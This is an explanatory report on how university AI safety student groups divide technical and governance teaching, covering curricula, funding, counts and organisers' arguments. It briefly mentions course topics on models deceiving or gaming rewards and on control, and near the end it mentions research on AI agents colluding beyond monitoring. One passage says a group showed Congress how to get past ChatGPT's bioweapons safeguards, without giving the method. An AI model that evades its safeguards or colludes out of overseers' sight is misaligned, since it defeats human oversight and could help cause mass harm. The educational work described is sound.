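# Technical and governance programmes in university AI safety student groups

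## What the groups are and what their two kinds of programme teach

A university AI safety group is a club, usually led by students, whose members study how advanced artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and what might prevent it. Such groups spread through American, British and European universities in the early 2020s. Many grew out of local clubs for effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good. The groups teach two subjects, technical AI safety and AI governance. Technical AI safety is research on AI systems themselves, such as interpretability, evaluation and training methods, to make them behave safely. Alignment is the part of this research concerned with getting a system to pursue the aims its designers intend. AI governance is the study and practice of steering AI through law, regulation, standards, company rules and international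 agreements. "Policy" is the part of governance that concerns governments, though student groups use the two words almost interchangeably in course names.

Groups combine technical and governance teaching in different proportions. One may run a single technical course with a policy session near the end, while another runs separate technical and policy tracks in parallel. Some have a governance arm, meaning that policy work has its own leaders within the wider group. An arm that became an independent organisation would be a spin-off, but a policy group that other students founded separately would not. The directory *Communities* (2026), last updated on 30 March 2026, illustrates the range: Oxford's group supports both governance and technical work, Rice University's runs a fellowship in each, and the entry for the club at the University of California, Los Angeles, mentions research but not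 policy.

### From a first course to a first job

Most students join through an introductory fellowship, which is a reading and discussion course of about six to ten weeks and, despite the name, is usually unpaid. Groups run it in small cohorts, each led by a facilitator. The version run by MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), the student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is typical. According to MAIA's *Get Involved*, sections of about ten people met weekly for eight weeks in fall 2026, with two facilitators, a free dinner and no homework.

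People who finish a fellowship can apply to become members. At Harvard, the AI Safety Student Team (AISST) generally expects applicants to have completed its technical or policy fellowship, and has a separate application for each. Members get weekly meetings, 24-hour access to an office, talks by outside researchers and a weekend retreat each semester. AISST says on an undated membership page that it has around 95 members, from the undergraduate college and the graduate schools of engineering, arts and sciences, government, law and business.

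Members then attempt some real work. MAIA and a local nonprofit, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, hold bootcamps outside term, where students learn enough machine learning to reproduce published papers. Some groups also supervise research projects, with at most mixed success, but many organisers would rather send members to specialised outside programmes. The largest of these is SPAR, a part-time remote scheme that pairs beginners with experienced researchers. Kairos, the nonprofit that runs it, counted 80 projects and 309 participants in the fall 2025 round. SPAR takes policy and strategy projects as well as technical ones, so students from either track can apply.

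The last step is a job. MAIA says its members and alumni have worked at places including OpenAI, Anthropic, the evaluation organisation METR and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and that some alumni are in policy and other non-technical roles. A list like this doesn't show how many people took the first step.

### How the technical emphasis began

The groups took their model from AGI Safety Fundamentals, a semester-long reading group on alignment. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks.) Richard Ngo, who later worked on AI governance at OpenAI, created the curriculum in January 2021. Participants read for about two and a half hours a week, then met for an hour and a half in groups of four to six, each with a facilitator. The topics ranged from an introduction to machine learning, through ways for AI systems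 to learn what people want from their behaviour or feedback, to careers. Participants didn't need a background in computer science. In spring 2022 at least nine universities and institutes ran the alignment course locally, including Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford, Harvard and MIT.

The alignment course included little governance. Reynolds's *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* lists the course's weekly topics in early 2023, by which time the organisation BlueDot was running it. Week 7 covered governance by default, but a cohort could take agent foundations, a more mathematical topic, instead and finish the course without studying any governance.

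Groups that wanted to teach policy could use a governance curriculum that Effective Altruism Cambridge, the group from which BlueDot grew, offered in 2022 alongside the alignment course. But organisers were then advising each other to advertise to computer science students through department mailing lists and friendly professors, and a group that recruits there will mostly meet people who want to hear about machine learning. The founders also aimed to promote technical work. When the Harvard AI Safety Team (later AISST) announced itself in 2022, it said its purpose was to encourage undergraduates to pursue careers in technical AI safety, and suggested that other groups might do well with a similar format.

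A year later The Harvard Crimson reported that the Harvard team had grown to 35 students from Harvard and MIT, with roughly 50 others in its fellowship. The aim has since broadened. A September 2025 handout from the Berkman Klein Center (2025), Harvard's research centre on the internet and society, describes AISST as a community of "technical, law, and policy students". The *Communities* directory still gave the 2022 purpose in March 2026, so sorting groups by their one-line descriptions could be misleading.

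### How many groups there are

In 2022 one organiser counted 16 university groups with significant AI safety activities, then raised the figure to about 30 that November. Only a few had any governance programming. The count included effective altruism clubs that did substantial work on AI safety, so some of the 16 were not AI safety groups by name. By 2024 organisers estimated that there were about 70 groups worldwide.

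Newer counts cover different things. In fall 2025, Pathfinder, a Kairos programme that supports student organisers, had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries. At least 51 universities therefore had an existing or planned group, and the count misses the many groups that have no fellow in a given term. In 2026 the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which looks for students willing to found new groups, reported that 37 of the top 100 American universities had a group. This is the most recent count, but it covers only one country and leaves out smaller institutions.

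Groups also lapse. New York University appeared in the 2022 tally through its effective altruism club, but in 2026 the Seeding Initiative listed it as a priority school in need of a founder. A rising total can hide a fair number of lapses, which make any statement about "the groups" at a given date less reliable than it looks.

### Who pays

Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, funded most university AI safety groups until July 2025, when it closed its university group programme and handed the funding to Kairos. In its announcement, it said that it likes to move small grants programmes elsewhere when it can, and that it had previously seen no clear candidate to take this one on. It also thought organisers had done better with active support, which Kairos was better placed to give. Open Philanthropy said that its view of the value of student groups had not changed.

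*Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025), published on 22 July, describes the replacement, which merged Open Philanthropy's grants to organisers with the mentoring scheme that Kairos already ran. Under Kairos's published terms, each group gets $500 to start with, and longer-term funding once its organisers have drafted a budget with a mentor's help. Selected graduate students can receive a stipend for their time. A group with no legal entity spends through a capped payment card from a sponsoring nonprofit. Kairos expected groups to get about as much funding as they would have before.

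Policy groups are explicitly eligible for Pathfinder. The first announcement limited the programme to groups "focused on AI safety or policy", and Kairos' *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!* invites students who organise "technical AI safety or AI policy university groups". A separate call by Topaz adds groups on AI security and on the welfare of AI systems. A club that works only on policy can therefore apply for the same money and mentoring as one that works only on interpretability, though these calls don't show how many have done so. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Kairos set aside a share for policy when the funding moved, and the new programme's wording doesn't prove that the old one excluded policy groups.

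Funding has since grown considerably, with Kairos (2026) announcing $50 million over two years from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) for all its programmes. By then, Pathfinder had grown from 15 organisers a semester to over 100, and Kairos was hiring a team to start groups at more universities and pay regional organisers to support several groups each. Kairos also argued that the field's biggest shortage had shifted from researchers to generalists, meaning people who can run projects and organisations. That may make technical work less dominant in the student groups, though a generalist is not the same as a policy specialist.

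### A technical and a policy syllabus side by side

Harvard's AISST runs one introductory fellowship of each kind. In spring 2026 both lasted eight weeks, met for two hours a week over a meal and had the same application deadline. AISST asks applicants to its *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* to be familiar with basic machine learning concepts, such as deep neural networks and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). For its *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship*, it considers earlier policy work helpful but not required. The policy fellowship has drawn people from law, political science and public policy as well as from technical fields.

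The table compares the policy course with a technical curriculum of the same length, *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* (2025). That document has no group's name on it, but its contents fit what AISST lists for its technical course. The policy titles for weeks 1 to 3 come from AISST's summer 2025 draft, and the title for week 4 comes from an earlier spring draft by AISST. The later policy topics come from the spring 2026 description, which lists them as questions and doesn't assign them to weeks.

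| Week | Technical (*Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum*) | Policy (AISST) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Reward misspecification, learning from human feedback, deception | Introduction to machine learning and AI |
| 2 | Goals and goal misgeneralization | Overview of risks from advanced AI systems |
| 3 | Current trajectory and risk stories | Safety standards and regulations |
| 4 | Mechanistic interpretability | Audits and evaluations |
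| 5–8 | Control; scalable oversight; red teaming; policy, evaluations and careers | Liability; compute and export controls; competition with China; mandatory disclosures by AI companies |

The technical course starts with how developers train a model to behave. In learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that score well. Because the score measures approval, a model can raise it with answers that only seem right. On tasks that people cannot easily check, training may reward these as readily as correct answers. MAIA's *Week 2*, from the parallel course at MIT, covers the same gap between what designers want and what they manage to specify. According to MAIA, better proxies for the real aim narrow the gap but do not close it.

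Goal misgeneralization is a separate problem, because it can arise even when the reward is correct. An agent trained on mazes whose exit is always in the top right corner may learn to find exits, or it may learn to go to the top right. Both produce the same behaviour in training, so the difference shows only when someone moves the exit. MAIA's *Week 3* describes the general worry that a model may learn to rely on cues that correlate with reward during training but not in use.

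Interpretability is the attempt to work out what a neural network is computing by examining its internal parts as well as its answers. If it worked well enough, a researcher could check whether a model had learned "exit" or "top right" without moving the exit. People disagree about whether it will, and the courses cover that disagreement. MAIA's *Week 6* ends with an argument by the researcher Neel Nanda that interpretability will never reliably catch a deceptive AI and should be one defence among several.

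The remaining technical weeks are about what to do in case training has failed. Control research is the study of safeguards meant to hold even if a model is trying to get round them. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI on work too hard for a person to check directly, for instance by having two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Red teaming means attacking a model to find out how it fails.

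The policy course covers background for its first two weeks and then what a government or a company could do, including audits, compute governance and export controls. An audit, ideally done by outsiders, examines whether a model or its developer meets some standard. Much of it relies on evaluations, which test what a model can do and what it tends to do. Compute governance means influencing AI development and use through the chips that train and run AI systems. Because advanced chips are physical objects that can be traced, a government can find out who holds large numbers of them, influence who gets more, and withhold them from those who break the rules. Export controls are one form of compute governance, and the course covers how well American limits on selling advanced chips abroad have worked.

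Liability rules determine who pays when an AI system does harm. In MAIA's *Week 7*, students compare negligence, where the injured person must show that the developer was careless, with strict liability, where the developer pays however careful it was, and with special statutes passed by individual states. Liability appeals to people who distrust detailed regulation because a company that would have to pay for harm has a reason to find its own precautions.

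#### Where the two overlap

The two courses overlap more than their titles suggest. Both assign Ajeya Cotra's 2021 introduction to why alignment could be hard as a core reading in week 2. Both also use the same video on neural networks, although the policy students watch only the first twelve and a half minutes and the technical students get it with six other items in an optional week of preparation. The policy course therefore teaches a simplified version of the technical problem before covering what should be done about it.

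Both tracks cover evaluations. Technical students read about how to build a test for whether a model can carry out long tasks on its own, while policy students read about who should have to run such a test and what should happen when a model fails it. Both tracks also cover compute. One of the further readings in the technical curriculum describes a scheme in which chips record their own use and inspectors visit large data centres to check the records, a topic that could fit either track. The fall 2025 course run by TAISI, the University of Toronto's student group, is almost a copy of BlueDot's alignment curriculum and spends its seventh week on "technical governance approaches".

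AISST separates technical and governance teaching more sharply. Its technical course covers parts of the alignment problem, often through research papers, and AISST says, "We don't discuss the governance implications of these problems". It sends people who want to study those implications to the policy fellowship, and students can take both. But the last week of the unsigned Spring 2025 curriculum includes a primer on safety standards and a catalogue of regulatory tools. MIT's technical course spends a full week on liability, compute governance and export controls, three of the main subjects of Harvard's policy course. MAIA still sends students who want a whole policy course to Harvard.

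### How policy courses vary

Technical courses resemble one another because so many are based on a single curriculum. Groups are starting to use Harvard's policy syllabus in a similar way. BASIS, the student group at the University of California, Berkeley, adapted its fall 2025 policy course from the Harvard syllabus and added its own material, including an opening reading on the difference between AI safety and AI security. The first three regular sessions of the fall 2025 policy course run by BAIST, the Brown AI Safety Team, had nearly the same titles as Harvard's first three weeks.

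A term later, in spring 2026, BAIST's course at Brown was quite different. After a session on foundations, it covered governance frameworks, audits and evaluations, compute governance, American policy, the European Union and China, and the Middle East and North Africa, with one session for a guest topic. No session was titled as an introduction to machine learning or an overview of risks. The stated purpose also changed. The fall course concentrated on preventing catastrophe and aimed to equip students to begin a career in AI safety. The spring course dealt with safety, regulation and current geopolitics, and aimed to give students knowledge for their "career beyond Brown", whatever the field.

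Northwestern's course departs further from the Harvard pattern. In *Winter 2026 AI Governance Fellowship*, Northwestern's AI Safety & Governance student group planned for students to map which people and organisations hold power over AI, then study AI in warfare, the prevention of AI-assisted coups, copyright law, and regulation in the United States, China and the EU. Copyright would look out of place in the Harvard course, where nearly every topic bears on severe risks from advanced systems. The Northwestern course also takes much less time. The group described it as six weeks long, but its dates, Thursdays from 22 January to 12 or 19 February, allow for four or five meetings, each with a one-hour core. Harvard's eight two-hour meetings add up to roughly three times as much.

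Policy courses change quickly even within one group, partly because AI policy does. An early AISST draft had students read a section of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The summer 2025 draft replaced it with an article explaining the order, which President Trump had by then revoked. By spring 2026 AISST was asking students to compare whole strategies, such as pausing AI development, American dominance and international cooperation. A 2020 paper on the insides of a neural network can stay useful to technical readers for years, but someone has to rewrite a policy syllabus nearly every term, and the results will differ depending on who does it.

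### Ways to measure a group's split

Whether a group is "mostly technical" depends on what one counts. At least half a dozen measures are possible, and they can give different answers for the same group in the same term.

The easiest way to compare a group's technical and governance teaching is to count its courses, because groups advertise them. By this measure AISST is evenly balanced, with one introductory course in each, and MAIA is wholly technical. If weeks are counted instead, MAIA spends one in eight on policy. Neither count reflects that MIT students can take the Harvard policy course, as some of MIT's doctoral students have. Two neighbouring groups that divide the work between them will each look more lopsided, or more balanced, than the choice open to their students. Counting courses also gives Northwestern's course of a few evenings the same weight as Harvard's, which runs for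 eight long evenings.

Application numbers measure demand, though advertising affects them. AISST reports over a hundred applicants for each of its two courses and says it accepted about half, which again points to an even split between the courses. These are rough figures for unspecified past terms. The technical course's page invited applications for spring 2026 but listed only four earlier rounds, the last in fall 2023, so its numbers may well date from then. They are consistent with the Crimson's report of roughly 50 fellows in March 2023. Adding the two sets of applicants would count some people twice, since a student may take both courses.

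The number of places a group offers depends on how many facilitators it can find as well as on how many students want to join. A group with many policy applicants but only one person able to lead a policy discussion will offer mostly technical places, even if most of its applications are for policy. Northwestern's organisers say a lack of experienced facilitators keeps them from accepting more people.

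Retention, the share of a cohort's starting members who are still attending at the end, can differ between the two tracks. Suppose, as an invented example, that each track starts with 50 students, and that 40 finish the technical course and 25 finish the policy course. The tracks have equal numbers of places, but about 62% of the students who finish are from the technical course. Retention depends on things that have little to do with the subject, such as whether there is dinner, whether students do the reading during the meeting or at home, and how hard the application was.

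Research projects and other advanced programmes often focus more on technical work than the introductory courses do. MAIA offers members hands-on machine learning training and a bootcamp, but lists no policy equivalent. AISST has a separate membership application for each track but does not break down its total of around 95 members by track, so it is unclear whether its membership has the same balance as its introductory courses.

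How organisers spend their time may be the best guide to what a group cares about, but it is the hardest to see from outside, because each programme gets one paragraph on the programme page however long it took to organise. A bootcamp with teaching assistants can take more hours to organise than several reading groups, and a policy course borrowed from another university takes far fewer than one written from scratch.

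## The case for putting technical work first

Organisers who put technical work first usually do so because of who their members are. Most members study computer science or mathematics, so a technical course is the one the group can fill and its organisers know how to teach. Organisers also think that a hard problem attracts such students better than a moral appeal does. In its 2022 announcement, the Harvard AI Safety Team argued that technical undergraduates were particularly well suited to begin careers in AI safety. It deliberately kept its website and meetings heavy on research and light on general discussion of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or some comparably permanent disaster. The founders thought that reading and doing research would build skills that lead to jobs, and that it was better for morale than sitting around talking about scary things. In *Undergraduates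 Ramp Up Harvard AI Safety Team*, Nyandoro quotes the founder Alexander Davies, who first calls AI safety "an interesting technical problem" and then adds that few problems today may matter more.

Technical knowledge is also useful to people who end up in policy. If a law requires companies to test their models for dangerous abilities before release, it will work only about as well as the tests do, and someone in government has to know how a test can miss an ability that the model has. AISST makes a similar argument for its technical course, which it expects to be "highly useful context" for later work on policy. But it says its policy fellowship would be even more useful to people set on governance, so the argument works best for students who haven't yet decided whether to focus on governance.

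People who deal with governments offer some support for putting technical work first. Russell Wald, then policy director at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), says in the institute's *Stanford Names 12 Tech Ethics Policy Fellows* that Washington lacks the technical expertise to make informed decisions about AI. In response, the institute places graduate students from fields such as computer science and electrical engineering in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, according to its *Tech Ethics & Policy Summer Fellowships*. But the fellows are also supposed to learn how ideas become law, which a course on interpretability would not teach them.

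The remaining argument is that organisers have limited time. In *The Tree of Life*, a 2022 plan for Stanford's group, Mukobi estimated that one organiser working ten hours a week could lead two reading groups of eight students, hold five half-hour individual meetings and put on one event. On that estimate, each organiser can take 16 students through the introductory course, whatever its subject. Adding a policy track divides those 16 places between two courses, and somebody then has to choose a second set of readings, keep it current and be able to lead the discussion. A group with two organisers and a dozen keen students could easily end up with two half-empty courses.

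When experienced organisers from more than a dozen groups compared notes in 2024, most of them strongly agreed that a few well-supported programmes are better than many thinly supported ones. This favours running one course first, but not necessarily a technical one. A group whose organisers study law could use the same reasoning to start with policy.

### Harvard and MIT in fall 2022

The best-documented example is the fall 2022 term at Harvard and MIT, which organisers of both groups described in *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* as the term was ending. In three months, the groups had grown from about 15 students reading papers together once a week to two large organisations. Their introductory technical course drew over 230 applicants and enrolled about 130 of them in 13 weekly cohorts. About 60 were still attending when the organisers wrote. The groups also ran two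 weekly governance fellowships, which together started with 15 people and still had 14.

The organisers aimed their advertising at technical students. They posted on the course sites, Slack channels and mailing lists of advanced computer science and mathematics classes, and approached undergraduate majors, graduate programmes and related student clubs. They also asked well-connected members to message their friends, including people they had done problem sets with. The messages presented alignment mainly as a set of unusual and interesting technical problems that also mattered a great deal. The organisers thought this had worked well and that other groups should copy it.

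The organisers put similar effort into finding facilitators and had confirmed most of them over the summer. All but one had done research on their reading group's topic. Most were PhD students, and others had finished doctorates or were working full time as researchers. The organisers believed this improved the discussions and made the programme look professional. They probably could not have found enough equally experienced people to teach 13 governance cohorts that autumn, and they don't report trying.

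The enrolment figures are decent evidence for putting technical work first, but not as strong as they look. Near the end of term, the technical course still had 60 people and the governance fellowships had 14. But the technical course had kept about 46% of its starting members, compared with 93% for the governance fellowships. I would not give much weight to the governance figure, since a single dropout changes it by almost seven percentage points.

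A commenter from Stanford made the same point under the organisers' post, suggesting that the governance participants were probably already interested in the subject and that a larger cohort might have a higher dropout rate. The commenter also wondered whether ten people per technical cohort had been too many; the governance groups averaged seven or eight. The organisers attributed some of the losses to MIT, where attrition was significantly higher than at Harvard and the programme started later and had no office. They don't say how many people applied for the governance fellowships or how they advertised them, so we can't tell from the small enrolment how many students would have come if they had promoted both courses equally.

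It is also unclear how much of the technical course's popularity came from the technical pitch. The groups had free food, printed readings, a well-placed Harvard office and over a dozen organisers who each worked more than ten hours a week. The Harvard team's founders had also spent the previous semester on outreach about existential risk, handing out copies of *The Precipice* (a book on the subject) and running reading groups and weekly dinners. They credited this outreach with a big portion of the team's early success. At least the first members, then, had already been drawn in by a more moral appeal.

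Participants' preferences are somewhat better evidence. Many fellows named recent interpretability research as their favourite part of the course. It came in weeks 7 and 8, after many others had dropped out, and the organisers concluded that they should introduce technical material sooner. This is a reasonable guess, but the praise came only from fellows who had stayed. The organisers don't mention asking the dropouts whether more interpretability would have kept them.

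Later organisers have been less willing to play down the danger. In a vote at the 2024 workshop, nine people agreed that advertising should explicitly mention catastrophic risks, and almost nobody disagreed. A group can mention these risks and still lead with the technical problems, but the vote doesn't fit well with the idea that moral concerns put technical students off.

Technical work came first in fall 2022, but students could still work on governance. The research programme that the two groups launched that term paired 20 students with mentors in AI safety or governance. The organiser who posts as Xander123 also advertised a governance workshop in Washington for the following February.

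### The question from Southern California

A student who had just helped start a group at the University of Southern California (USC) asked the Harvard and MIT organisers how valuable their governance track was compared with their technical ones. The student thought governance was important and didn't want the whole field to be technical, but every member of the USC group was stronger in technical subjects than in philosophy, politics or economics. The student wanted to know whether it was worth recruiting non-technical members and running a governance track the next semester, or whether it would be better to focus on the members they had.

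One of the organisers replied at length to the student's other questions, about research projects, reading groups and curricula, but did not answer this one. The organiser had said at the start of the reply that they would answer only some of the questions and that busier colleagues might answer the rest, so the omission shouldn't be read as a no.

Parts of the reply do bear on what a small technical group should run. USC had no one with as much research experience as the doctoral students at Harvard and MIT, and the organiser advised against starting a research programme without such mentors. The organiser expected students to get little from projects they devised themselves, and worried that a frustrating project could put them off AI safety entirely. Teaching machine learning skills seemed almost as valuable and much easier to do well. This applies the argument for running one good programme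 to the choice between technical programmes. The same argument would count equally against a governance course that nobody in the group was equipped to lead.

The organiser also warned that advertising a course on AI attracts people who are excited about AI and don't much care about safety. A group may end up teaching machine learning to students who then make AI systems more powerful. The existing curriculum spent several weeks on safety first, which let uninterested people leave before the technical material. The plan to move the technical material forward could reduce this advantage, because early interpretability might well keep more people in the course, including some the organiser would have been content to lose.

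USC's group eventually compromised by combining alignment and governance in a single course, which let it teach governance without finding enough students for a separate track. The undated syllabus from USC AI Safety is for groups of five to ten people, whose backgrounds might be in mathematics, neuroscience, philosophy, law or policy. It warns that participants who know one area well may find the other less interesting. The group's more advanced activities remained technical. USC AI Safety's *Curriculums*, also undated, announces two technical fellowships and a reading group, led by graduate students and a professor, that aimed to produce ideas for conference papers.

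### What MIT, Berkeley and Stanford offer in 2026

MIT's student group, MIT AI Alignment, still puts technical work first. Its spring course had one policy week, according to its *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026). That summer, the group updated the interpretability session with newer methods but kept policy to one week. It also holds a weekend retreat with Harvard's group every semester, covering both research and policy. The group reports more than 300 active members, so a lack of members is no longer an obvious reason for having no full policy course. A better reason is that Harvard's policy course is close enough for MIT students to attend.

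Berkeley's group, BASIS, also has policy programmes. It ran a policy fellowship in fall 2025, followed by a hackathon on American AI policy that was open to participants from around the country. The hackathon's first round took place online from 23 January to 1 February 2026, and the group invited finalists to Berkeley for a second round that began on 27 February. The fellowship is partly technical. Its early readings include an explanation of neural networks and a paper on alignment from the perspective of deep learning, which fits the claim that policy students need some technical grounding.

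Other descriptions of the Berkeley group make it sound much more technical. The undated forum profile of the Berkeley AI Safety Student Initiative (BASIS) mentions a student-taught course and a research programme for people interested in robust and interpretable machine learning, but does not mention policy. BASIS's *Fall 2024 Projects* (2024) offered five projects meant to introduce students to machine learning safety research. But Good Ventures, which funded a $227,000 grant to support the group, lists policy alongside education and research as part of the group's focus. Berkeley is therefore a poor example of a purely technical group, at least since fall 2025.

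It is unclear whether Stanford AI Alignment teaches policy in 2026. Its public profile gives its mission as moving students into AI safety careers, building a community and doing research, but lists no courses. Stanford HAI's *AI Policy Working Group* describes a programme in which graduate students and researchers work with faculty on projects about AI and governance. Undergraduates would have to find policy work elsewhere. The programme is also separate from the student group, so it shouldn't count as the group's policy track.

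### Whether technical recruiting creates its own justification

The argument from membership is circular. A group that advertises in advanced computer science classes, describes its subject as a technical puzzle and asks members to invite their friends will end up with technical members, whatever students elsewhere in the university want. If its organisers then cite those members as a reason not to teach governance, they are treating the result of their own recruiting as evidence of demand.

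In 2022, the Harvard and MIT organisers recruited this way, and the USC student gave the group's technical membership as a reason to doubt that a governance track was worth running. A milder form of this recruiting continues at MIT, where MAIA requires no background for its introductory course but especially encourages people with machine learning experience to apply.

Harvard's later experience suggests that the objection has some merit. AISST's policy fellowship has had a hundred or more applicants, and it has taken in law and public policy students whom an announcement in an advanced mathematics class would have missed. Harvard has large professional schools that many universities lack, so USC might not have found as many applicants. But a group can evidently have a technical membership while many other students at its university have an unmet interest in policy.

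Technical-first organisers can fairly reply that they never meant their membership to be a sample of the student body. The Harvard team set out to produce technical researchers and recruited accordingly. Its organisers could reach computer scientists through classes and friends, and could find doctoral students to teach them. Reaching law students would have meant building a second network and finding more facilitators in a term when the organisers were already struggling to manage their tasks. A new group with few people therefore has a good reason to begin with technical work, even if plenty of students would have liked a policy course.

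The reply is weaker for an established group. A group with hundreds of members and paid support has the resources to find out whether people want a policy course, and it can't learn this from the makeup of its existing membership. Mukobi's plan for Stanford included a better method, which was to invite students of engineering, policy and social science to the same introductory session and only afterwards ask whether they preferred technical work or governance. Students would take the technical curriculum by default, but those better suited to governance, such as public policy students, could take a governance course instead. Mukobi thought broad recruiting was especially important for non-technical roles, because people suited to them were less likely to discover the field on their own. In June 2023 Mukobi added a note that the group had diverged significantly from some of these plans, but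 didn't say whether it had dropped the broad invitation.

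## The case for running both tracks in one group

Several student groups teach both technical AI safety and governance, usually because they think progress in each depends on the other. The Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI) trains people in both because it regards AI safety as "a sociotechnical issue", according to its *About Us* page. Rocio Perales Valdes, a co-director of Georgia Tech's student group, argues in an April 2026 news story from the university that governance constantly has to adapt because AI systems gain abilities quickly and unpredictably, and that people need both technical tools to evaluate the systems and rules to apply to them.

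This is a good argument for having both kinds of people in the field, but two separate clubs could supply them. The case for a single club depends on what the tracks can share and what students in one track gain from the other.

### What two tracks can share

Running both tracks in one group mainly saves organisers' time. Technical and policy fellowships require much of the same work, such as advertising, sorting applications, fitting cohorts to timetables, booking rooms and ordering dinner. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative, which ran both kinds of fellowship in both terms of 2025–26, gives this work to newer organisers chosen through a two-week trial. It advises other groups not to have a policy lead handle fellowship application logistics or a research lead fill in finance spreadsheets. A separate policy club would have to find its own people for these jobs.

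*Reflections on Building an AI Policy Student Group* (Robins, 2026) describes a policy-only group that Robins started at George Washington University in January 2026. Robins spent about 15 hours a week on it and lost the first month to publicity and finding organisers. The group ran as part of the campus chapter of the Alexander Hamilton Society, a foreign-policy club, and used that club's official status, newsletter and contacts. So a new policy programme benefits from joining an existing organisation, but that organisation needn't be a technical AI safety group.

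The two tracks can easily share speakers. The guests named in AISST's *Membership Application* include the law professors Larry Lessig and Jonathan Zittrain and Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic. Members who join through either of Harvard's courses attend the same weekly meetings, which cover alignment research and policy proposals.

Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative held eight speaker events over the year, and the spring ones drew a median of about 45 people in person and ten online. Some speakers explained their own technical papers, and the organisers found that audiences struggled to follow. The organisers now want more talks on strategy and on why AI safety matters, which would presumably suit policy students better too. The university gave the group a free conference room for its fellowships and for members to work in.

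Money is a weaker reason to combine the tracks, since a policy-only club can get Pathfinder funding too. Kairos paid most of the costs of Robins's group, which were at most a few thousand dollars for the semester. A combined group saves its organisers from writing a second budget, but they could probably have raised the money for separate groups too.

### What each kind of student learns from the other

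Policy students often lack technical knowledge. Robins deliberately kept the George Washington group non-technical so nobody would feel excluded. By the end of the semester, Robins doubted that most members could explain what a token is (the unit of text, often part of a word, that a language model processes), what a GPU is (the chip used to train most AI models), or how training on human feedback works. Robins warned that people in AI policy can often tell when someone lacks this knowledge, and then don't take them seriously.

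This was an organiser's impression, not a test result, but Robins had little reason to disparage the group. Robins also felt underqualified to teach technical subjects and suggested that future organisers hold joint events with the computer science department. A group with a technical track already has people who could teach these subjects, though it still has to arrange for policy students to meet them.

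Technical students can also do things for a policy audience that policy students would find hard. In February 2025, Georgia Tech's group showed members of Congress how to get past ChatGPT's safeguards, including those meant to stop it from giving out information about biological weapons. Yixiong and Parv write in *Lessons from a Year of University AI Safety Field Building* that publicity about the event helped the group's reputation on campus and renewed interest in its governance work.

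Some students may also be better suited to the other track. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, an organiser's guide from early 2025, argues that AI systems may soon do most alignment research themselves. A student who needs more than three years to become a useful technical researcher could be too late to contribute. Governance has fewer people working on it and less existing research to catch up on, so the guide suggests directing such students there, or to technical work that supports governance.

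Robins points out from the policy side that a career in government can take a decade or longer to build. This weakens the argument, because if time is as short as the guide assumes, many policy students will also be too late. The guide more practically suggests that students answer governments' requests for public comment on AI policy. They can do this while still at university and find out whether they like the work.

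Organisers should find it easier to send a student to another course in their own group than to a club whose organisers the student has never met. Organisers at Georgia Tech hold about four one-to-one meetings a week with newcomers, where they could suggest a change of track. But the group's detailed figures don't include how many students switched or took both courses, so this benefit is plausible but hasn't been measured.

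### Three ways to combine the tracks

#### Parallel courses at Harvard and Columbia

At Harvard, a student who took AISST's technical and policy fellowships in the same term would spend four hours a week in meetings for eight weeks. Columbia's group, CAIAC, also lets students take both. Its *Policy Fellowship*, written for spring 2026, and *Technical Fellowship*, from spring 2025, each describe an eight-week course with two hours of meetings a week, a meal, and no homework.

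This design needs two sets of teachers, but a group can save work by borrowing nearly everything else. At Columbia's CAIAC, members with research experience in AI safety lead the technical cohorts, and those with academic or professional experience in policy lead the policy cohorts. CAIAC's description of its policy course matches that of Harvard's AISST almost word for word. It also uses AISST's sentence listing past policy fellows' academic backgrounds, so the list is poor evidence of who attends at Columbia.

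Students are also not equally able to take both courses. A computer scientist can join either group's policy course without preparation, but a law student would need to learn some machine learning before taking the technical one. Columbia recommends introductory material for people who need it. Still, the policy students who know least about the technology, and would learn the most from the technical course, are the least able to take it. They have to rely on the introductory weeks of the policy course and whatever they pick up from other members later.

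#### A shared core at Oxford

Oxford's group, OAISI, dealt with this problem by teaching everyone together first. Its *AI Safety Fellowship HT25*, held in the January to March 2025 term, ran for six weeks at two hours a week. All fellows spent the first three weeks on the risks from advanced AI and the main strategic questions. For the last three, they joined either a technical or a governance cohort to study ways of reducing those risks. Cohorts had five to eight people and did all their reading during the sessions.

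The course provisionally replaced OAISI's *Strategy Fellowship*, which ran in autumn 2024 and had similar aims. The fellowship was partly for people already working on technical safety or governance who wanted to understand how the two interacted. The new course kept some of this mix but let people specialise.

A small group with a shared core doesn't have to guess how many students will want each subject, and students choose after learning something about both. A facilitator for the first half probably doesn't need to be a specialist. Oxford let facilitators lead one half or both and paid them by the hour, so someone who knew only about governance could teach for three weeks.

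Students got less depth, with six hours on their chosen subject compared with 16 in Harvard's policy course. They also couldn't choose entirely freely, because they had to be accepted again for the second half, and OAISI considered their backgrounds as well as their interests. A programmer who wanted to try governance might have had to argue for it. OAISI later listed the fellowship among its previous programmes, so Oxford may no longer teach this way.

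#### Separate leaders at Nottingham

At the Nottingham AI Safety Initiative (NAISI), Zachary Levin leads the technical stream and Lloyd Rhodes Brandon leads the governance stream. Each stream has its own curriculum. The technical sessions draw on BlueDot's alignment course and on ARENA, a practical programme that teaches the machine learning skills used in alignment research. The governance sessions draw on BlueDot's governance course, among other sources.

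Rhodes Brandon cofounded the group, has taught its governance course, and is studying part-time for a master's degree in policy research. Rhodes Brandon also helps people from non-technical backgrounds move into AI safety, and researches how AI agents might collude in ways that nobody can monitor, a topic that would fit well in a technical course. The governance stream therefore has its own leader and stays connected to the technical side.

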